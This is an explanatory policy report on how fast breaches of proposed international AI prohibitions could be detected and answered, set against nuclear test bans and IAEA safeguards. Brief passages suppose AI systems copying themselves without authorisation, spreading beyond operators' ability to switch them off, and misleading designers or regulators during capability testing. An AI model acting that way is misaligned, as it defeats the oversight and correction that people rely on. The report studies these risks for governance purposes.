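# Detection Time and Irreversible Harm in Prohibitions on AI Activity

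## AI prohibitions and the nuclear test comparison

Scientists, campaigners and some politicians have proposed international prohibitions on certain AI activities, including letting an AI system copy itself onto other computers and training a model beyond a set size. Most prohibitions work after the fact, when someone detects a violation and a penalty or repair follows. This only helps if detection comes while a useful response is still possible. Bans on nuclear testing largely meet this condition, but some of the proposed AI prohibitions may not.

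When a state explodes a nuclear device in a tunnel under a mountain, seismic stations in other countries record the shock within minutes. Within hours, foreign governments know the location and rough size of the explosion. They cannot undo it, but they fear it much less than the weapons the state might build with the results and the tests its rivals might hold in reply. Both of those usually take months or years, so sanctions, negotiations and military preparations can still affect whether they happen.

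A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, and its weights are the numbers that make it work. If someone steals a copy of those weights, nothing goes missing, because the laboratory still has its own copy. If the security team finds the transfer in its logs three weeks later, it can fix the vulnerability, call the police and perhaps identify the thief. But it can't undo the theft, because the thief may have made more copies by then and no inspection could prove that the last one is gone. The laboratory also can't patch, monitor or switch off a model that runs on someone else's machines.

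The difference between the two cases is less sharp than described above. Sanctions cannot erase what weapons scientists learn from a test, and stolen model weights are of little use to a thief who lacks the chips to run them. Still, a test becomes known early, while others can still affect what follows, whereas a theft may not be discovered until it is too late to do so.

### Terms

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal of September 2025, define red lines as specific bans on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to allow in any circumstances. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, distinguishes bans on uses from bans on behaviours. A ban on a use restricts what people may do with an AI system. For example, nobody may use one for mass surveillance, even if the system is capable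 of it. A ban on a behaviour requires developers to build the system so that it never does the forbidden thing, even on request.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large model may have a trillion of them. At two bytes each, they take up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer portable drive. A training run is the computation that produces the weights. Thousands of chips process a huge amount of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers a little at each step.

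Compute means computing capacity, or the number of operations that a task uses. For training, engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do roughly 10^15 such operations a second. Ten thousand of them, running at 40 per cent of that rate, need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A training run of this size therefore occupies a large building for a month, but one person can copy the resulting model with a cable.

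Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without authorisation. The copies can run only on machines with suitable chips, and somebody has to pay for those machines or fail to notice who is using them.

In this report, a breach is any act that a prohibition forbids, whether or not anyone notices it. A crossing is a breach of an AI prohibition that may be hard or impossible to undo. The standard example is autonomous replication.

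A monitor is any person or system that watches for breaches, such as a seismic station, an inspector, a company's security team, or a program that logs outgoing traffic. Verification is the larger job of establishing whether the parties are keeping to a prohibition. It includes collecting the monitor's data, telling a breach from an innocent event (a bomb from an earthquake, or a theft from a routine backup), and letting the other parties check the conclusion. A monitor doesn't stop breaches itself, so a person or government has to act on its findings.

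Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after a breach. A government that expects sanctions after a nuclear test may decide the test is not worthwhile. Deterrence by denial instead makes the breach likely to fail. A thief who expects a model's weights to be encrypted and outgoing bandwidth to be limited may not try to steal them.

The first kind depends heavily on the monitor, because a breach must be detected before anyone can punish it. It also requires attribution, or establishing who committed the breach. Denial can in principle work without either, just as a locked door can stop a thief whom no one sees or identifies.

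### The red-line proposals

The best-known early list of AI prohibitions came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines. One is that an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability that an AI system creates. The other four prohibit AI systems from unduly increasing their own power and influence, substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, and consistently misleading their designers or regulators about any of the other red lines.

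The signatories compared their project to the scientific and governmental coordination of the Cold War, but their wording is quite different from a test ban's. Three of the five lines say that no system should be *able* to do what they prohibit. Read literally, such a line is breached as soon as a capable model exists, possibly long before any copy appears on a stranger's server. This leaves time to act but makes monitoring harder, because a capability gives no outward sign and somebody has to test for it. The line on deception covers systems that undermine those tests, a problem that doesn't arise with warheads, whose owners can mislead inspectors but which can't do so themselves.

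IDAIS also set out how governments might enforce the lines. Each country would register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Access to global markets would depend on domestic rules that meet a common standard, and an international audit would check those rules. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross a line. Most of these measures would apply before a line is crossed, so the scientists were evidently not relying on punishment alone.

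The *Global Call* followed eighteen months later, on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York. More than 200 prominent people had signed it by its launch, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). By July 2026 the organisers counted more than 300, and over 90 organisations. The signatories want governments to agree on international red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

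The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* contains no draft of that agreement. It gives examples (AI control of nuclear launches, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation of humans, the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure), but the organisers say they endorse none in particular and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably helped attract so many signatures. It also postpones the hard part, because the examples differ greatly in how a breach would be discovered and what anyone could do next. A regulator who finds an unlawful surveillance system can order its operator to turn it off, which stops most of the harm, but nobody can give a comparable order once self-copying agents are loose.

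*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* treats autonomous replication as easy to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. Power-seeking is harder to define, since it is unclear whether a system is seeking power when it asks for more computing capacity to finish a job its user gave it. The essay argues that developers should prove before release that a system will not cross a red line, but on whether they can do so for many current language models, its answer is "probably they cannot". The case for requiring proof in advance rests partly on the claim that fines and prison terms cannot deter an irreversible loss of human control.

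### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

No binding international agreement prohibits autonomous replication, training above a compute limit or any other crossing, and nothing suggests that one will exist by the *Global Call*'s deadline. On 24 November, five weeks before that deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks by late 2027, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

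Some binding law exists below the global level. The EU's AI Act bans, among other things, social scoring and AI that manipulates people subliminally. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty, but it only requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation against mass surveillance and social scoring. The AI Act addresses self-copying and stolen models through duties on developers rather than a ban. Its recitals list self-replication among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce, and these developers must also protect their models against theft.

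The United States and China have got as far as talks on AI, holding their first dialogue in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said its purposes include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

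The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to launch any major military operation without a person taking part. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) It is unclear whether the dialogue also held a formal session in November.

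The incident channel bears most directly on detection, but it is weaker than it sounds. Lee and Hedlin pointed out in their October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently give their governments the information that such a channel would carry. No US federal law specifically requires them to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. A hotline can shorten the time between one government's learning of a crossing and the other's, but it does not help the first government learn of it sooner.

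At the end of September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to settle dates, which CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due and an independent committee of each board should have met to review compliance.

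One purpose of the controls is to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, which is about as close as the accord comes to addressing autonomous replication. Better internal monitoring could well help a company notice a crossing sooner. But the accord, as Lee and Hedlin note, doesn't require companies to report to regulators or set a deadline for reporting, so the company might not tell anyone else.

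The organisers of the *Global Call* consider red lines feasible because even rival states share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. But talks on autonomous weapons, one of their own examples, suggest that a binding ban would be hard to get. In Geneva on 21 November, governments agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing themselves to binding rules. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules quickly and that arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia had opposed them. Any single country can block a deal because the talks run by consensus, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explained.

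Autonomous weapons may be an unfair test of AI prohibitions, though, because armies want them. No army wants a model that copies itself beyond anyone's control, so a ban on autonomous replication might meet less resistance. A ban on large training runs would meet more, because companies and governments want to do them. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

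### The test ban treaties

Two treaties prohibit nuclear tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its parties to explode nuclear devices in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It allows underground tests if the radioactive debris stays inside the testing state's borders. The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on inspections for underground explosions, which were then hard to tell from earthquakes, so the negotiators roughly limited the ban to environments where they could verify compliance. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, anywhere and of any size, and provides for a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections. It has never entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without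 ratifying; India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed must still refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. Inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, but most of the monitoring stations already operate.

The comprehensive ban is not fully binding law either, but states have mostly behaved as though it were. In the twenty-five years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device. Some reasons for this restraint have nothing to do with monitoring. The established nuclear powers, for example, had already run more than two thousand tests among them and could rely on simulations. But a government considering a test in those years also had to assume that others would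 detect it within hours and would still have ways to punish it.

If someone steals a copy of a model's weights, or a model begins to copy itself, the breach may not be detected in time and the harm may not be reversible. A binding red line signed by every government would not change that on its own. It is unclear whether detection after the fact can deter a breach when nobody can undo the harm.

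## Detection time, response time and time to irreversible harm

Whether a monitor is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm can be done. An inspector who visits once a year will catch a state that is building a reactor, which takes several years, but probably not one that needs ten days to shape plutonium metal into the core of a bomb.

### The condition for a useful response

Detection time (D) is the time from the start of a breach until someone able to respond knows of it. Response time (L) is the time that this person or government then needs to assess the finding, establish who is responsible, decide what to do and do it. Time to irreversible harm (H) also starts with the breach. It ends when no available response can restore the earlier position at a bearable cost. The response can work only if

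D + L < H.

Subtracting L from both sides gives D < H − L. The difference H − L is the response window (w), and detection is timely if it falls within this window.

Suppose a state needs 60 days to turn nuclear fuel into a bomb, and other governments need 20 days to confirm a report and stop the work. The window for detection is then 40 days. If an inspector notices missing fuel on day 30, the governments finish on day 50, with ten days to spare. If she notices on day 45, they finish five days too late, even though the bomb was still 15 days from ready when she raised the alarm. If the governments need 70 days instead of 20, the window is minus ten days, and even a camera that caught the removal as it happened would not help. The governments would have to agree faster, or somebody would have to slow the state's work.

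Much of the research on verifying AI agreements is about detection time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, surveys ways to detect covert violations by well-resourced states but does not cover enforcement. Studying detection separately is sensible, but a government also needs to know how long its response would take and how soon the harm would become irreversible to tell whether it would have time to act.

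The wording of a prohibition determines which step counts as a breach, and therefore how much time inspectors have before the harm. If a state may lawfully hold plutonium, a ban on building bombs leaves only days or weeks between the breach and the harm. Under a ban on holding plutonium, the breach comes months or years earlier, so inspectors have far more time even if they are no better and the state takes the same steps.

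D and L also affect each other. An inspector who reports the first odd reading gives governments an early warning but weak evidence, which they may spend months disputing. If she waits for the laboratory results, D is longer but L may be much shorter. The condition depends only on the sum of the two. Since nobody knows any of the three intervals exactly in advance, planners have to work with the probability that D + L is less than H.

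### Suspicion, detection, attribution and disclosure

The year a breach "came to light" can refer to the year of suspicion, detection, attribution or public disclosure. Suspicion begins when somebody has signs of a breach that are too weak to act on. Detection occurs when someone able to respond knows of the breach, and this ends D. Attribution happens during L. Public disclosure can happen at any point or not at all.

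In Iran's case these dates are years apart. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center traces the first information about undeclared nuclear material in Iran to the 1990s. Nothing pointed to a particular site that inspectors could visit until 2002. The initial evidence came from an Iranian opposition group, according to *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able to Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012). The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, did not formally find Iran in breach until late 2005.

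The three years after 2002 count toward L rather than D, and better sensors would not have shortened them. The Belfer Center's account attributes the delay to politics. The IAEA's director general refused to call the violations non-compliance because he thought governments should make that decision, and the governments were hoping to negotiate a settlement.

Governments can also detect a breach without disclosing it. In 2007 Israel bombed a secret, nearly complete Syrian reactor without first reporting it to the IAEA, because it was unwilling to stake its security on an uncertain process at the IAEA and the UN Security Council. Israel could destroy the reactor within days of deciding to, while the IAEA had not yet detected it. Detection time and response time therefore depend on who is responding. Similarly, an AI company may discover a breach and keep quiet, leaving its government still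 to detect it.

Attribution can be disputed even in nuclear safeguards, where missing plutonium comes from a known plant in a known country, because the government can blame somebody else. Pakistan said that A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear secrets to Iran, Libya and North Korea, had acted without its approval. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched uranium as recently as 2000 and had experimented with other undeclared material as far back as 1979, but said the scientists had not told senior officials. As Roberts points out, a state that can plausibly blame others may avoid sanctions.

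A response that is itself destructive needs a careful assessment first, so L has a minimum that no hotline or standing committee can remove. The Iraq war of 2003 is the standard warning against shortening L by skipping some of the checking, because governments went to war on wrong conclusions about Iraq's weapons.

### Degrees of irreversibility

H ends when the harm becomes irreversible, and harm can be irreversible in more than one way. Some harm is physically impossible to undo. Nobody can bring back the dead or make scientists forget how to build a weapon.

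Other harm is reversible in principle, but nobody will accept the consequences of trying to reverse it. North Korea is the only country to have acquired nuclear weapons in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most states renounced them. A foreign army might be able to destroy those weapons, but the attempt could start a nuclear war, so the governments that object to them have not tried. The definition of H therefore refers to a bearable cost. This makes H partly a matter of judgement, because a government that fears for its survival will bear more than one protecting a trade interest.

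A breach can also take away the ability to respond. A surprise nuclear attack might destroy the forces and the government that would have answered it. A state with a few hidden bombs gets some of the same protection from a response just by threatening to use them. H then ends before the main damage begins, perhaps years before, because others can no longer safely stop the state, even though it has hurt nobody yet. An AI system that had spread so far that its operators could not switch it off would put them in a similar position, even if it had not yet done any harm.

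The size of a harm and its reversibility are separate matters. A power cut across a whole country may cost billions, but engineers can usually restore the supply within days. If someone fells a 400-year-old oak, nobody alive will see a new one reach that age, yet most people would get over the loss. South Korea's scientists can't unlearn what their experiments taught them, but little seems to have come of that knowledge. A prohibition that relies on punishment after the fact is weakest against harm that is both large and irreversible.

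In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why irreversibility deserves weight of its own. They considered a decision to develop a wild area before anyone knows what the area is worth. In a simple example, a dam would be worth 20, and the valley it would flood is worth either 30 or nothing, with equal chances. A survey will soon show which. Building the dam now is worth more than keeping the valley for ever, which is worth 15 on average. Waiting for the survey is better still if the delay costs little, because the government can then keep the valley if it is worth 30 and build the dam if it is worth nothing. That is worth 25 on average. Building at once would therefore give up 5, the value of being able to choose later with better information.

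News of a breach is also information that arrives later. It is worth most before H, while people still have a choice.

### Danger signals and effective verification

Most experience with these intervals comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over 50 years of international monitoring and more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. All other arms control since the Second World War has produced two major agreements with such requirements.

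The idea behind D + L < H dates from the first efforts to control the atomic bomb. In January 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and chaired by David Lilienthal, to study the problem. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they wanted a plan that would give "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" if a nation took steps towards atomic war. The signals had to come early enough for other nations to take suitable action, alone or together.

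That requirement calls for an early signal, which means a short D, and an unambiguous one, which shortens L because governments have less to argue about. The consultants also allowed for a joint response, which usually takes longer than one government acting alone. They had years in mind. Acheson's committee considered a well-equipped nation that could build atomic weapons in five years, and estimated that the first planned release of American information might save it up to one year.

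The consultants started by studying inspection and concluded unanimously that it could not give security on its own. Their main reason was political. Rival governments would fear and suspect each other as long as they could run plants whose output was easy to turn into bombs, and the consultants thought no inspection system could withstand that pressure. Inspection was also technically difficult. Peaceful and military work with uranium involve many of the same steps, so an inspector who saw a plant running normally would learn little about its owner's intentions. A single enrichment plant of the type then in use might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank, and the host country would resent them. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able scientists would take such dreary work. Inspectors would also fall behind the technology, and they could not search effectively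 for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Keeping up would be at least as hard for inspectors of AI, where methods change every few months.

Their solution was to take the dangerous activities away from governments. Under the plan, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, stocks of uranium or fissionable material, or the plants that could produce them. An international authority would own them all and try to spread them among countries in a strategic balance, because the consultants wanted no country to end up helpless if the arrangement collapsed. A government would be in breach if it had its own enrichment plant, so inspectors would not need to guess what it planned to do with the product. The time available for detection and response would therefore start long before anyone built a bomb.

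The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations, which never adopted it. Later treaties left weapons and plants under national control, and American officials settled for a narrower test for verification. *SALT II*, a paper on verifying the 1979 treaty of that name between the United States and the Soviet Union, describes the purpose of verification as protecting the agreement's benefits rather than winning legal points. On this view, the United States needed to detect a secret effort to develop and suddenly deploy weapons in strategically significant numbers, but not every small departure from the text.

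Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the best-known version of this test in a speech in December 1987. A week earlier, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF* (1988) preserves the speech. Nitze argued that verification is effective if it detects any militarily significant violation "in time to respond as necessary", and that the ability to detect and respond also deters violations.

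Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere, but argued that it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing. A month later he told the Senate that a secret force would be costly and risky to keep and would become steadily less reliable (Belcher 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*). The number of missiles that might be hidden was in dispute. Senator Jesse Helms cited classified estimates that the Soviet Union had up to 300 more than the 650 it had declared.

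Under Nitze's test, a monitor may miss a breach and still be good enough if the breach leads to no serious harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the American standard similarly, as detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. If the response offsets the threat, the violator gains nothing from cheating. The test therefore depends on the response as much as on the monitoring. It also depends on the harm building up slowly, as it did with missiles that needed crews, bases and test flights.

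This fails if the permitted position is already close to the forbidden one. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the warheads loaded on American and Russian missiles, but let both sides keep spare warheads and missiles with room for them. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, complained that Russia could legally prepare a breakout and load the extra warheads quickly in a crisis. He cited an estimate that this would add about a third to its missile warheads. Inspectors could check only 2 to 3 per cent of the force each year.

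The US Senate had seen this problem and made ratification conditional on the president certifying every year that American satellites and other national means could give "timely warning" of Russian preparations to break out. The condition concerns preparations because warning of the breakout itself might come too late. Smith may not be a neutral critic, since he had worked for the Senate Intelligence Committee on the case against the treaty. He concedes that Russia appeared to have complied, although he thinks the weak inspections make this hard to know.

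### Timely detection in IAEA safeguards

The IAEA has gone furthest in putting numbers on these intervals. Its safeguards system checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian plants. The model agreement under the NPT sets two aims for safeguards, which are timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material and deterrence of diversion by the risk of early detection. *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983) explains how the agency's advisers turned these aims into provisional targets.

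A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could make one bomb, allowing for waste. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope. Low-enriched uranium must be enriched much further before it can be used in a bomb, so the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, about the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

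Conversion time is the shortest time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops, tested its methods and made all the non-nuclear parts, and it leaves out the time for transport and final assembly. Conversion time is therefore a cautious estimate of H if the harm is one finished bomb.

The detection goal is the longest D should be. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compared the goals then in force with the conversion times. Some of the figures had changed slightly since 1983.

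| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals determine how often inspectors need to check a site. Accounting for the material can also be wrong. Inspectors measure a random sample, and the IAEA wanted them to have a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a missing significant quantity and a false alarm rate below 5 per cent.

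When real diversions are rare, a 5 per cent false alarm rate means that most alarms are false. If material is missing in one check out of a thousand, a thousand checks would produce about one true alarm and up to 50 false ones. The IAEA's staff therefore investigate anomalies before accusing anyone, and most turn out to have minor causes, such as printing errors or faulty instruments. Investigating keeps the rate of false accusations far below 5 per cent, but the time it takes counts towards L.

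These figures are possible because nuclear material is scarce, radioactive and fairly easy to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. There is also no agreed amount of AI activity, equivalent to the significant quantity, below which a breach does not matter much.

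### Are the goals timely?

On the IAEA's own figures, detection and response are not fast enough for plutonium metal. A state that removed 8 kilograms the day after an inspection could have the metal parts ready by day 10, and the inspectors might not notice until day 30. Detection time (D) is then three times the time to irreversible harm (H), so even an immediate response would come too late. Transport and assembly would lengthen H, but probably not by three weeks.

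The gap comes from the rule the IAEA used to set its goals. Detection time only had to be of the same order of magnitude as conversion time, which the IAEA took to mean up to three times as long. In 1983 it aimed for a detection time of two to three weeks for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The later goal of one month is about the longest the rule allows.

Cochran checked the conversion time against the making of the Hiroshima bomb. Allowing two days for the metal to travel from the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, he estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts in nine days or less. So he accepted the estimate of seven to ten days and called the monthly goal puzzling. But he thought even a ten-day goal would be inadequate, because the IAEA's staff could not write their report and its board could not refer the matter to the Security Council in that time. In the terms used above,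 L is longer than H and the response window is negative.

He also doubted that the significant quantities were small enough. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had argued in an earlier report that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. It estimated that a skilled designer could make a one-kiloton bomb from about a kilogram of plutonium. If that is right, a state could remove enough plutonium for a bomb without reaching the amount inspectors are trying to detect.

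Measurements of powders and solutions had an uncertainty of about 1 per cent in 1983, and 1 per cent of what passes through a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, can exceed a significant quantity. Cochran calculated that a state with such a plant could divert enough for a bomb in about a month without the accounts revealing it. Unless an informer came forward or a camera recorded the removal, the diversion would never be detected and D would be infinite.

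More frequent checks would help, but to measure everything in a plant, the operator has to stop production and clean out the equipment. This often takes longer than the seven to ten days that the inspectors are trying to beat, and most operators would accept only one or two such stoppages a year. Between stoppages, the IAEA relies on partial counts, cameras and seals, and at some large plants on inspectors who are always present.

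### Assurance, deterrence and state-level evaluation

The IAEA answered that safeguards also serve to reassure, as well as to catch a bomb-maker in time. Most states do not cheat, and regular inspection lets them prove it to their neighbours, who then have less reason to seek weapons themselves. This assurance has value even if inspectors would be too slow to stop a determined cheat. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reports that by the late 1980s many member states cared more about assurance than about deterrence, and that experts still disagreed about what "timely" should mean.

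The agency also thought a sudden diversion unlikely. It reasoned that a state that wanted a secret reserve would more likely take small amounts over several years. Collecting enough for a bomb would then take a long time, so inspectors would not have to be fast. A state in a hurry could leave the NPT on three months' notice, which would alert everyone. This argument is weaker now than it was in 1983, because in January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal took effect immediately.

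Deterrence was the other part of the answer, and it might work even if discovery would come after a state had a bomb. Other states might also still be able to limit the damage, since one bomb is much less than an arsenal. This may well be true, but it replaces timely detection with punishment after the fact, and the IAEA has no power to punish. The IAEA acknowledged that detection would mean little to a state that did not expect effective sanctions, and that past collective sanctions, against Italy and Southern Rhodesia, had not worked very well.

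The record since then is poor. Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya all ran illegal nuclear programmes, and Roberts found that the IAEA appeared to have formally met its detection goals in all four countries at the time. Its inspectors discovered the violations in only one of them, North Korea. The goals applied to declared material, and most of the cheating took place elsewhere. The IAEA could therefore meet its goals at every site it knew about while a violation continued at a site it didn't know about.

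North Korea is a different kind of failure because its violations were detected early. Inspectors discovered them by 1993, soon after starting work, and the country did not test a bomb until 2006. Other governments had about 13 years to respond, enough for almost any plan, but they never found a response that was both effective and acceptable to them. Roberts uses an old question from the arms control literature, "after detection, what?", to describe this problem.

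After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA gained wider rights of access and began to assess countries as a whole. Under this state-level approach, inspectors consider all the ways a country could get material for a bomb and concentrate on the most likely ones. If the IAEA concludes that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, it may accept longer detection times. This is reasonable because the shortest conversion times assume that secret workshops already exist. A country without them would have to build them first, which makes H longer.

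It is hard to be sure that a state has no undeclared activities. Roberts warned that a government could earn a clean assessment and then take advantage of the lighter inspections. Russia and some other states object that the assessments may be subjective or rest on forged intelligence. The Belfer Center responds in its analysis that inspectors can visit a named location and check. *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept* (Larrimore, 2012) proposed keeping timely detection as an explicit aim and extending it to undeclared activities, which the old goals had not covered.

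None of this lengthens the time needed to shape plutonium metal. The Belfer Center's analysis, which generally defends safeguards, concludes that timely detection will always be very difficult, "if not impossible", where a state already has separated plutonium or can enrich uranium in centrifuges. Cochran wanted to ban states without nuclear weapons from holding a bomb's worth of plutonium, and from owning enrichment plants or any sizeable plant for extracting plutonium. The time available for detection and response would then run from the start of construction. He cites a study that found that building even a crude extraction plant would take four to six months, compared with ten days for shaping the metal. The extra time would help only if someone noticed the construction, and a centrifuge plant can be small. He quotes an estimate that one able to produce a bomb's worth of uranium a year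 could fit into 500 square metres, about the area of two tennis courts.

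## What other states can still do after a nuclear test

A government that already holds plutonium metal may be ten days from a bomb, which leaves inspectors almost no time. Other states usually have longer to respond once a government has tested a bomb, because the next thing they fear is an arsenal, and most countries have needed years to build one.

### From the explosion to the sanctions

North Korea's sixth test, at 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017, is a well-documented example. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the monitoring network, although the treaty is not in force. The technical times below come from the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017).

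| Time after the explosion | Step |
|---|---|
| Almost at once | 36 seismic stations contribute to an automatic detection, and member states can see the data |
| About 1 hour | Computers produce the first automatic analysis |
| A few hours | North Korea announces that it has tested a hydrogen bomb |
| 4 and 6 hours | Computers produce more refined analyses |
| 1 day | A senior UN official briefs the Security Council |
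| 2 days | Human analysts issue the reviewed bulletin |
| 8 days | The Security Council adopts new sanctions |

The US Geological Survey first estimated the test's magnitude at 5.2 and soon raised it to 6.3, while other agencies estimated 5.8, according to 38 North's *Sixth Nuclear Test Detected at Punggye-ri, Declared to be a Hydrogen Bomb* (2017). The CTBTO later settled on 6.1. For its reviewed bulletin, CTBTO analysts used 131 seismic stations and narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres, small enough for an inspection team to search.

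Seismic waves can identify an explosion but can't prove that it was nuclear. To prove that, the CTBTO needs to detect radioactivity, usually from xenon gas that leaks out of the ground and drifts to a monitoring station. Its stations found none after North Korea's 2017 test. JAEA's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea* reports no significant detections for three weeks after the test of 12 February 2013. Xenon then turned up in air samples taken on 8 and 9 April at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site. The CTBTO announced the finding on 23 April, ten weeks after the explosion (CTBTO, 2013). *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* (Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues, 2014) found that even then the gas could not show whether the bomb had contained plutonium or uranium.

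Governments have responded without waiting for this proof. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days after North Korea's first test, in October 2006, and two days before American intelligence announced that it had found radioactive debris in air samples. The slowest response, after the September 2016 test, took 82 days, mostly spent negotiating. North Korea made these responses easier by announcing its tests. If it had blamed an earthquake or a mining accident, attribution would probably have taken longer, at least for the smaller explosions.

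North Korea has never signed the test ban treaty, so its first nuclear test did not breach the treaty. The Security Council then prohibited North Korea from testing again, but it conducted five more tests.

### From one test to an arsenal

A nuclear test proves that one device works. A usable arsenal also requires bomb material for many more devices, warheads small and tough enough to fly, aircraft or missiles to carry them, trained crews, and secure storage. A state can work on these in any order and often starts before its first test.

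North Korea had separated enough plutonium for several bombs before its first nuclear test in 2006, but its one working reactor could add only about a bomb's worth a year. The test yielded less than a kiloton (the explosive power of 1,000 tons of TNT), which was probably a disappointment. North Korea tested again in 2009. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant, which gave it a second source of bomb material. It carried out three more tests in 2013 and 2016, and flew its first intercontinental missile in July 2017, nearly eleven years after the first test.

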